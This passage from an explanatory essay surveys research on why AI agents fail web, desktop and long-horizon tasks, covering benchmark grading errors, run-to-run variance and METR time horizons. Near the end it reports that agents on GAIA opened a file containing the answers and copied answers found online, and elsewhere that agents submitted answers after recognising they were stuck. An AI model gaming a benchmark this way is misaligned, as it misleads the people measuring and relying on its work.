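Miyai and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before acting. On tasks that required remembering a lot of information, its success rate was 5.6% with low reasoning effort and 44.4% with the default. Extra reasoning can help an agent work out an unfamiliar page, but it adds no knowledge of the site, so a gain this large suggests the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

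### Failures that were grading errors

WebArena's automatic check records some successes as failures, because it can reject a correct answer for its format or miss a change the agent made. Gan and colleagues reviewed every recorded failure in four sets of GPT-5.5 runs and found that 47 of them, roughly one in ten, were successes. Correcting these raised the success rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points, depending on the set.

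In one run, the agent and the software were both at fault. The agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, and by its fourth step it had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes. It then wrote several final commands in an invalid format. When it eventually wrote a correct one, the software still recorded an error.

The 102 failures in the table are those that remained after these corrections. The reviewers did not recheck runs that the automatic check had passed, so some of the 63 successes may also be mislabeled.

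Grading errors distort the evidence most on tasks that agents always fail. Miyai and colleagues examined the original WebArena, excluding the map, and found that three different models all failed 229 of the 684 tasks. About 134 of these (58.5%) were faulty, 75 because of errors in the task or its reference answer and 59 because of how the benchmark checked answers. One task was to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category. An agent bought a product with a perfect rating, but the benchmark marked this wrong because its reference answer was that the site couldn't sort by rating.

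If we treat consistent failure on WebArena as a sign of novelty, we will therefore mostly be counting broken tasks. The 58.5% figure covers only tasks that three older models all failed, so it can't be assumed to hold for the 102 failures in the audit.

### Blocked pages and missed pages on live sites

Copies of websites don't block visitors, but real ones often do. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained small web agents on live sites and inspected 100 of their failures on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. They attributed the failures as follows:

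- 51% to access and the environment, such as pages that wouldn't load or tests meant to keep out bots
- 27% to reasoning and knowledge, mostly losing track of one requirement among several
- 13% to misreading the page or clicking the wrong thing
- 9% to unclear tasks or wrong grading

The agent typically had a reasonable plan when a site blocked it, so these failures belong with the environment blockers in the terminal study. The 51% depends on the set-up. For their main results, the researchers used a paid browser service that gets past many of the blocks, but they did not use it for these runs.

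Of the 40 failures that were clearly the agent's own, 27 were in the reasoning and knowledge group. Yang and colleagues give an example of this kind of error. The agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to postcode 98011. It searched for "dentist" but left the site's location set to Quincy, Washington, then named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The address in its answer had the postcode 98848.

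Repeated attempts suggest that the agent could do most of these tasks. With the paid service, the finished agent succeeded on 64% to 74% of tasks in one attempt, depending on the benchmark, and solved more than 90% at least once in four attempts. The 90% figure may be somewhat too high, because a model graded the runs and had four chances to accept a wrong answer.

In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a very different mix of failures on live sites. Their tasks, such as comparing the prices and ratings of two pairs of football boots, require facts from at least two pages. They examined 100 failures by agents using GPT-4o and allowed each failure more than one label. In 90% the agent didn't reach every page it needed, in 40% it stopped early, and in 40% it relied too much on the site's search box.

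This differs from WebNavigator, where few failures came from not finding a page, but these agents had no map, and the tasks were built so that missing one page would spoil the answer. The labels also overlap and exaggerate navigation problems. For example, an agent that answers after finding the price of the first pair of boots has missed a required page, but only because it stopped looking.

In the same work, an agent completed 6% to 8% of tasks on two English-language health sites, none on an Italian or a German site, and 2.9% on a Japanese one. The gap may reflect unfamiliarity, but the scores are all too low, and the sites too different, to single out language as the cause.

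### Stronger agents

There are better set-ups than the one in the GPT-5.5 audit, which completed 38.2% of its tasks. WebNavigator reached 63.3% on the full WebArena with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the two sets of tasks differ. The audit's detailed labels are useful, but the proportions of each type of failure could be quite different for a better agent.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., November 2026), a benchmark for web agents, tested agents on 300 new tasks across 20 sites, with a limit of 50 actions. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best score, 62.3%.

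Both are coding products that the researchers connected to a browser. Five such agents failed 633 of their 1,500 runs, and 14.5% of those failures reached the action limit. Among agents in a simpler browser scaffold, most of which used weaker models, 52.2% of failures reached the limit.

The coding agents' tools also had no separate scroll command. An agent could request a text version of the page and search it for a word, so it had little reason to scroll. The audited agent's tools may therefore explain much of the largest category in the GPT-5.5 audit.

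The scaffold mattered a lot for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 29.3% of the tasks in the simpler scaffold and 48.0% in OpenCode, another coding tool. The model and the websites were the same, so unfamiliar websites can't explain the difference. Familiarity with the tools might explain part of it, if Gemini's training included more tools like OpenCode's.

The coding agents earned partial credit in 59.2% of their failures. Kerboua and colleagues describe the causes only through examples, and several resemble the unfinished sales report. An agent using Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered the details for a sales order and filled it in, but ran out of actions before saving it. Codex created six files on its own machine but failed to put all of them in the online folder the user wanted. Claude Code concluded that a page called "my summer vacation" didn't exist and gave up, while the other agents found the page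 and published it.

WebArena-Pro also allows a rough check on whether unfamiliar sites cause failures. Its makers built 11 of the 20 sites themselves with the help of AI, so the models had presumably never seen those sites in training. Both travel sites are in this group, whereas three of the five business sites are existing open-source products. The four best agents averaged about 54% on the travel tasks and 52% on the business tasks. If new sites were a major obstacle, the agents should have done clearly worse on travel.

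Only 26 of the tasks involved travel, and they may have been easier than the business ones. The two travel sites also imitate Google Flights and Airbnb, so an agent could rely on what it already knew about booking sites. A site whose buttons did something unexpected would be a much harder test.

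## Computer-use agents: why the same task succeeds once and fails the next time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks several times to measure the chance variation that complicated the web audit.

The agents operated a Linux desktop, mostly by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday jobs such as duplicating two slides or filling the blank cells in a spreadsheet. After each run, a script checks the state of the machine, for instance whether a saved file has the right contents. Most researchers exclude eight tasks that need Google Drive, leaving 361.

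One agent, GPT-5 with a scaffold called Agent S3, attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten attempts.

### Always, sometimes and never solved

By these figures, the agent always solved about 36% of the 361 tasks (roughly 130), solved 42% only some of the time (78 minus 36, or roughly 152 tasks), and never solved 22% (roughly 79).

The agent was clearly able to do the tasks it solved in all ten runs, but ten successes don't prove perfect reliability. An agent with a 95% chance of solving a task on each run would solve it ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

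By Lee's reasoning, the sometimes-solved tasks show unreliability rather than a lack of ability, so ordinary errors should be easiest to find there. These tasks also account for many of the failures. In a separate comparison with three runs per task, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of runs. If that average also held over the ten attempts, about 42 of every 100 runs failed, 22 on never-solved tasks and 20, or nearly half, on sometimes-solved ones. The equivalent share in Lee's Toolathlon data was about 15%, with weaker models and only three attempts.

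The agent failed the never-solved tasks for different reasons. It may have lacked the ability, made the same ordinary error ten times, or faced a task that nobody could pass. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed every OSWorld task and found serious errors in about 10%. One task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" of films that the reviewers couldn't identify. Another 8% or so of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes only if it recognizes this.

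*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 57 recorded failures on OSWorld and found that 10 of them (17.5%) weren't the agent's fault. In eight, the agent had found a valid solution that the scoring script rejected. The other two came from broken tasks, one of which concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

Broken tasks can explain only part of the never-solved group. By August 2026, the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* passed 90.2% of the tasks, so no more than about 10% were impossible to pass. GPT-5 never solved 22%, so more than half of those tasks were within reach of a later system. On those tasks, GPT-5 either lacked the skill or kept making the same mistake. The benchmark's maintainers revise tasks from time to time, so the versions the two systems ran on may differ slightly.

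Dong and colleagues diagnosed 122 genuine failures from OSWorld and four web benchmarks. The most common cause, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Clicking in the wrong place or choosing the wrong control caused only 7.4% of failures. The two AI models used as judges agreed only moderately on these diagnoses (a kappa of 0.41), but people reviewed every case where they disagreed.

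### Comparing each task with itself

To find out why results varied, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one condition at a time and compared three runs of each task before the change with three runs of the same task after it. They compared within tasks because tasks differ so much in difficulty that a small change in the average is hard to interpret.

Their main tool was McNemar's test. It treats a task as reliably solved only if all three runs succeed, and it ignores every task whose status stays the same. If *b* tasks become reliable after the change and *c* tasks stop being reliable, the test computes

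χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the change had no effect, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Suppose 60 tasks improve and 40 get worse. The net gain is 20 tasks and χ² is 4.0, which is just significant. If 30 improve and 10 get worse, the net gain is again 20 but χ² is 10, because far fewer tasks got worse.

McNemar's test misses partial progress, such as a task going from one success in three attempts to two. The researchers therefore added the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses.

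### Randomness, plans and wallpaper

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so randomness is an obvious possible cause of inconsistent results. The researchers removed it, in only three small open models, by having the model always take the most likely word and by making its calculations independent of whatever else the server was processing. In a further test, they also gave the agent the same plan in every run, which the model had written from the instruction and the first screenshot before attempting the task.

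| Pass^3 | Normal | No randomness in the model | No randomness and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Removing randomness made two models significantly more reliable and one significantly less reliable. Without randomness, a model whose most likely choice is wrong makes that mistake every time.

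It also did not make the results identical. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. The model was now deterministic, so the remaining variation presumably came from the computer. A window that opens half a second late produces a different screenshot, which can lead the agent to act differently.

The fixed plan added little, and UI-TARS did worse with it. Plans based on experience were more useful. To write them, a model compared earlier successes and failures on a task, labeled as such, and gave advice for the next attempt. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi K2.5's from 0.382 to 0.424, with both starting from the clarified instructions described below. So part of GPT-5's unreliability came from choosing a worse method on some runs than on others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.673 to 0.632 in the first round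 and recovered to 0.662 in the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often worked through code, whose effects don't show on the screen, so the advice was based on an incomplete record.

The agents were also tested with changes to the desktop's wallpaper, icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone. Pass^3 fell from 0.454 to 0.416 for GPT-5, from 0.612 to 0.557 for Claude and from 0.357 to 0.355 for Kimi, but only Claude's fall was statistically significant. A new wallpaper doesn't make the situation novel in any way that matters to the task, so failures of this kind are closer to ordinary errors. They also seem to be a fairly small part of the problem.

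### Clearer instructions and second attempts

Changes to what the agent knew about the task had larger effects. In one experiment, GPT-5 read each task's grading script and rewrote the instruction to include details that the script checked but the user hadn't mentioned, such as a file name or format.

In two others, the agent could retry up to five times after a failure. In one, it was told only that the attempt had failed. In the other, it also got feedback from a simulated user, a language model that had information about the grading and could see what the agent had done.

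| Pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clearer instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries without feedback | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Retries with feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped slightly more than five extra attempts did. Kimi, by contrast, gained little from clearer instructions but a great deal from being told that it had failed, which suggests that many of its failures were slips it could correct. Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents also repaired their work after being told only that it had failed.

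The gains from feedback are harder to interpret. The simulated user sometimes named the exact setting to change, so the feedback could have supplied knowledge the agent lacked as well as clarified a vague request. A run with retries can also contain six attempts, and it depends on a reliable way to detect failure, which few users have.

Clearer instructions made GPT-5 more successful but not much more consistent. The average success rate minus pass^3 gives the share of all runs that succeeded on a task the agent failed in another run. For GPT-5, this was 12.2% with the original instructions (0.576 − 0.454) and 10.5% with the clearer ones (0.681 − 0.576). The share fell from 9.0% to 5.8% for Claude and rose from 15.1% to 17.3% for Kimi. Ambiguity therefore explains some of these agents' failures, but most of the variation between runs remained with the clearer instructions.

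### Whose error is an ambiguous instruction?

The cause depends on the task, and in some of the study's examples the grading is at fault. In one, the user asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive." Claude did, but the grading script checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The researchers treat the request as ambiguous, although Claude did what the user asked.

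Another instruction asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grading script accepted only three. The "clarified" instruction asked for three, and the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all of them. Its success rate rose because the clarification replaced the user's request with one the script could grade.

Some requests were vague. When a user asked GPT-5 to make Times New Roman the default font, it changed the default for the open document, but the script required a change for all future documents. Both readings are sensible, and a careful assistant might have asked which one the user meant.

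In other cases, the agent could have been expected to guess what the user meant. A user wanted the note "APP" added to a slide, and Kimi attached a comment where the script required speaker notes. People who give presentations would probably think of speaker notes first. Epoch AI's two reviewers noticed something similar when they disagreed about whether an instruction to "align" a text box was hopelessly unclear. The more familiar a reviewer was with the usual conventions for slides, images or code, the less often they judged an instruction hopelessly unclear. Some apparent ambiguity therefore comes from gaps in the agent's knowledge of how people normally do things.

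Rewriting instructions from the grading script could also make a task easier. One task asked the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a table using Google Scholar. The clarified version included the address of his profile, so the agent could skip the search where earlier runs had got stuck, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, 20 because they had become impossible and five because they had become trivial. But they looked for sharp changes in the success rate, so smaller hints could have remained.

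GPT-5's gain of 12 percentage points combines the effects of vague requests, faulty checks and helpful hints in unknown proportions, so it doesn't show how much vague requests alone hurt performance.

### Do agents know when to ask?

An agent that can't resolve an ambiguity should ask the user, but many tests don't allow questions, so the agent has to guess. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* shows that in one set of tests, the company told its computer-using agent not to ask the user anything.

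In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five essential details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. A database question might ask for "overcrowded" schools without defining the word. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those that addressed one of the gaps.

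Four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when they were given all the information. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing information, they solved 4% to 24%. GPT-5.5, tested later, reached 29%.

This fall is so large partly because the benchmark includes only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so missing any gap was likely to make an agent fail the whole task. How often the agents noticed a gap is more informative. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex 14%. Most gaps became apparent only during the work, and Claude found just 11% when it had the task description but couldn't inspect the database.

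Asking about everything also scores poorly, because the benchmark's main score combines recall (the share of gaps resolved) with precision (the share of questions that were relevant) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 53%, with precision and recall both at 53%.

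Trinh and colleagues then had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what had gone wrong. The patterns differed between model families:

- **GPT models** mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.
- **Claude** more often noticed the problem but failed to act on it. In 45% of its database failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or making something up, it had recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.
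- **Gemini** often stalled before taking the decisive step. On database tasks it stalled less when it could ask, but then took the wrong step more often.

The GPT pattern closely resembles the false premises in the terminal study. The percentages should be read with caution because some categories are small (Claude's 45% is nine runs out of 20). The judge's kappa of 0.93 measures only how consistent its judgments were when repeated, but the researchers also checked samples by hand.

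*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) further supports counting a failure to ask as an ordinary error. GPT-5.4 classified 22.6% of a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations as containing difficult user behaviour, most often missing details. When the researchers removed essential details from requests in their own test, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 44.0% to 24.8%.

Models can also learn when to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding useful questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. If agents failed to ask because each domain was unfamiliar, practice in one should have helped little in the other.

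*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld, tests agents on 108 desktop workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, with a simulated user who can answer questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older benchmark but completed only 20.6% of these workflows. The best result listed by Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark scores, has since reached 32.0%. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents could generally operate the programs and write code, but they lost track of requirements, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. In one task, an application for a US exchange-visitor document, weaker agents submitted incomplete forms instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. Only six of the 108 tasks specifically test whether an agent asks, so the results are weak evidence of how common that failure is.

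### What a mixed result can show

One success in ten attempts shows that the task was possible, that the scoring script could accept a correct result, and that the agent had the necessary tools and at least some ability. The other nine attempts could still have failed because the situation was unfamiliar to the agent.

Agents can succeed equally often but fail for different reasons. For example, an agent archiving a project in a program it has never seen might face two buttons with unclear labels and pick the right one half the time. Another agent might know its program well but forget to save its work half the time. Both would succeed in about half their runs, although the first has a novelty problem and the second makes ordinary errors. Explaining the buttons would fix the first agent's failures, but the second already knows how to save. A third agent could also succeed about half the time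 by guessing between two readings of a vague request.

Most OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten actions in popular programs, according to Epoch AI, so unfamiliar software is unlikely to explain most of the 42% that GPT-5 solved only sometimes. Live websites are another possible cause. About 10% of the tasks rely on them, and an agent that succeeded once can later fail without making a mistake if a page changes or blocks it.

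Newer agents have much higher average scores, but few published results show how consistently they complete the same task. Claude Fable 5 passed 86.0% of the tasks in the single run listed by Yutori. An agent with that score could solve anywhere from about 22% to 86% of the tasks ten times in a row.

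## Longer tasks: how much of the error is random

Statisticians have a standard way to separate errors that repeat from errors that come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied it to language models by running each model many times on the same task. They split its error into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies between runs (variance):

error = bias² + variance

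The variance share, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error. A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means none of its error is consistent.

When a task can only pass or fail, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If *p* is the chance of a pass, the average score is *p*. This falls short of a perfect score by 1 − *p*, so bias² is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Bias² and variance add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate.

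Take the two invented agents from the first section, which each fail a quarter of their runs.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A has a 75% chance on every task | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| Agent B always fails the same quarter of the tasks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

For pass/fail tasks, the variance share is also the chance that, after a failed run, the agent would pass the same task on another try. Agent A would pass these retries three times in four, and Agent B would never pass them. Lee's counts for Toolathlon imply a chance of about 10%.

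A low variance share doesn't prove that the failures have a fixed cause, though. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at every task, its failures are all random, but its variance share is only 10% because a second attempt will probably fail too.

On multiple-choice questions, switching from one wrong answer to another also counts as variance. Suppose a model never picks the right option and spreads its answers evenly over three wrong ones. A third of its squared error is then variance, even though rerunning it would never produce a correct answer.

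### What changed as runs got longer

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question for most of their tests. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They paired each question with ten random sets of example questions, and the model answered three times with each set. The leading models gave a probability for every option, so they could express doubt. The researchers also ran agents on software issues from SWE-bench and recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed.

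The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. All date from the first half of 2025, so the share of error due to variance may be quite different for current agents.

The random share of the error was higher on questions that took more reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions. On SWE-bench, this means a test that failed in a longer task was more likely to pass on another attempt.

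Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task, splitting them into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves had similar accuracy, but variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half.

Length could be a symptom of erratic behavior rather than its cause, since an agent that has gone wrong will often take more steps. Consistent with this, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made models erratic, a larger budget should have raised that share. Hägele and colleagues think the extra budget probably helps models backtrack and correct themselves.

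Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. The share of their errors due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend is noisy. Where the share rose, consistent mistakes fell faster than erratic ones as model size increased.

The researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts at each GPQA question. Averaging *E* attempts cut the variance, which is the random part of the error, to about 1/*E* of its original size and left the bias unchanged. An agent can combine several answers to a question or compare several drafts of a reply to a customer, but it can't do this with most actions in the world, such as sending a payment.

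### Random errors are not always ordinary

Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The variance share helps answer that question, but it doesn't measure how familiar a situation was to the agent. Both ordinary errors and novelty failures can be random or consistent, as the flight-booking example shows.

| | Ordinary error | Novelty failure |
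|---|---|---|
| Changes from run to run | Sometimes overlooks the 12:40 arrival | Guesses between two buttons of a kind it has never seen |
| Repeats every time | Always reads "lands before noon" as "departs before noon" | Always places a "hold" that charges the card |

In the desktop experiments, removing the models' randomness could make an occasional mistake happen every time, even though the tasks were just as familiar as before.

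Newer coding agents also make consistent errors that look ordinary. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents fixed many of their failures once told that verification had failed, but starting a fresh conversation without that feedback didn't help. If the failures had been random, a fresh start should have helped too.

A long run can also turn an ordinary error into a novel situation. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The training examples contained only the optimizer's own paths. In testing, each model continued from wherever its last step had taken it, so a small error could lead to a position unlike those in its training. Variance made up a growing share of the error over the run. The experiment doesn't show how much of that growth came from unfamiliar positions. A coding agent that has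 partly broken a program may also end up in a situation unlike those in its training.

### How small errors compound

Even a small error rate per step can ruin a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any error is fatal, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) breaks a typical airline request, "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option", into four subtasks: retrieving the customer's profile, finding the reservation, finding the cheapest alternative and changing the booking. At a hypothetical success rate of 95% per subtask, an agent would complete the whole request 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and that chance falls quickly as tasks get longer.

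| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The last two rows show that rare slips matter in long tasks. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% is barely noticeable on a single step, but the agent goes from usually failing a 100-step task to usually completing it.

Real agents often do better than this formula predicts, because they can repair errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes four out of five mistakes. Only 0.2% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Such repairs were common in the terminal study's successful runs.

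The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that an agent never errs on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts. It completes every easy task and only 13% of the hard ones, so most of its failures would recur on a second attempt.

The success rate per step also depends on the tools. Song and colleagues examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 in simulated systems for airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. They marked the first subtask that went wrong in each run, ignoring slips the agent later corrected. Depending on the model, 27% to 30% of the failures occurred because the agent didn't gather all the information it needed. In others, it had the information but compared or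 ranked it wrongly, broke a business rule, ignored an instruction or ran out of turns.

The researchers then changed the systems around the models without changing the models themselves. They made tools return more information at once and report changes of state explicitly. They also moved comparisons and rule checks from the models to software, and bundled calls that usually follow one another. On tasks they had not used to design these changes, average success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5%.

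This suggests many of the failures were ordinary. Finding the cheapest flight in a list is a familiar task, and the agent is more likely to get it wrong when the list is long and it has other things to keep track of. But the gains don't separate ordinary errors from novelty failures, because a tool that reports each change of state would also help an agent that had never seen such a system before.

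### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Both horizons refer to the human expert's working time, not the agent's, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

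To estimate a horizon, METR usually runs an agent six times on each of a large set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human.

The horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. METR published its newest figures in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No model reached the human standard on work that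 needs judgment.

Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks.

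Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the time horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

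METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough because the 26.7 hours come from a different index of AI ability, not METR's own tests. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

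A horizon alone doesn't show whether failures are random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its attempts at the mixed tasks, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved.

### Is there a constant risk of failure per minute?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent might have the same risk of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success would then halve with each additional half-life *h*, so that a task of length *t* succeeds with probability

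*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life is the 50% horizon, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The calculation uses the same compounding formula as before, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

If GPT-5's risk of failure were constant over the course of a task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes. METR's actual figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest.

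Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that the risk per minute probably falls as tasks get longer. Agents then do better than the original model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. A second parameter, *κ*, can represent this:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

The risk is constant when *κ* is 1 and declines when *κ* is below 1. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *κ* of about 0.67, though this check is only approximate because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost to run, cites a fit to METR's data with *κ* values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models.

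A falling risk can have causes other than the agent becoming more careful as it works. METR's data record whether each run succeeded, but not when it went wrong. Agents may make most of their fatal mistakes early, as they did in the terminal study. Unequal difficulty would produce the same pattern, because if an agent fails some tasks almost at once and completes others easily, success rates will drop sharply at first and then level off.

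Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provide good evidence that difficulty matters. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If task length determined an agent's chance of success and each run were independent, the runs would have all passed or all failed in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%.

They also found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. A constant risk can't explain this, because an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes would then complete 91% of 2-minute tasks but only 25% of 30-minute ones.

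The shape of the curve matters most at high reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the two formulas gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about two minutes if the risk is constant and about 15 seconds if *κ* is 0.67. Both figures are extrapolations, but they imply that an agent that can do hours of work could still fail more than one in a hundred tasks that take a person a few minutes. Most of METR's short tasks are probably within such an agent's ability, so many of those failures would be ordinary errors.

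## Reworded requests and broken tools: testing 15 models under small changes

In the half-life models, runs of the same task differ only by chance. Outside a benchmark, people phrase the same request in different ways, tools fail, and data formats change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much each of these changes lowers an agent's success rate. They released a first version in February 2026, then added newer models for the ICML machine-learning conference.

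The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database while following the airline's rules.

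The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required cancellations that the airline's policy forbade.

GAIA also needed fixes. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, explains that the agents could open a file containing the answers, and that many went directly to copies of the answers online. The agents also failed every task with an Excel file because the scaffold lacked a software component. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, so it had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer.

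### Four parts of reliability

The researchers took the four parts of reliability mentioned in the first section from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure each one separately:

- **Consistency** is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
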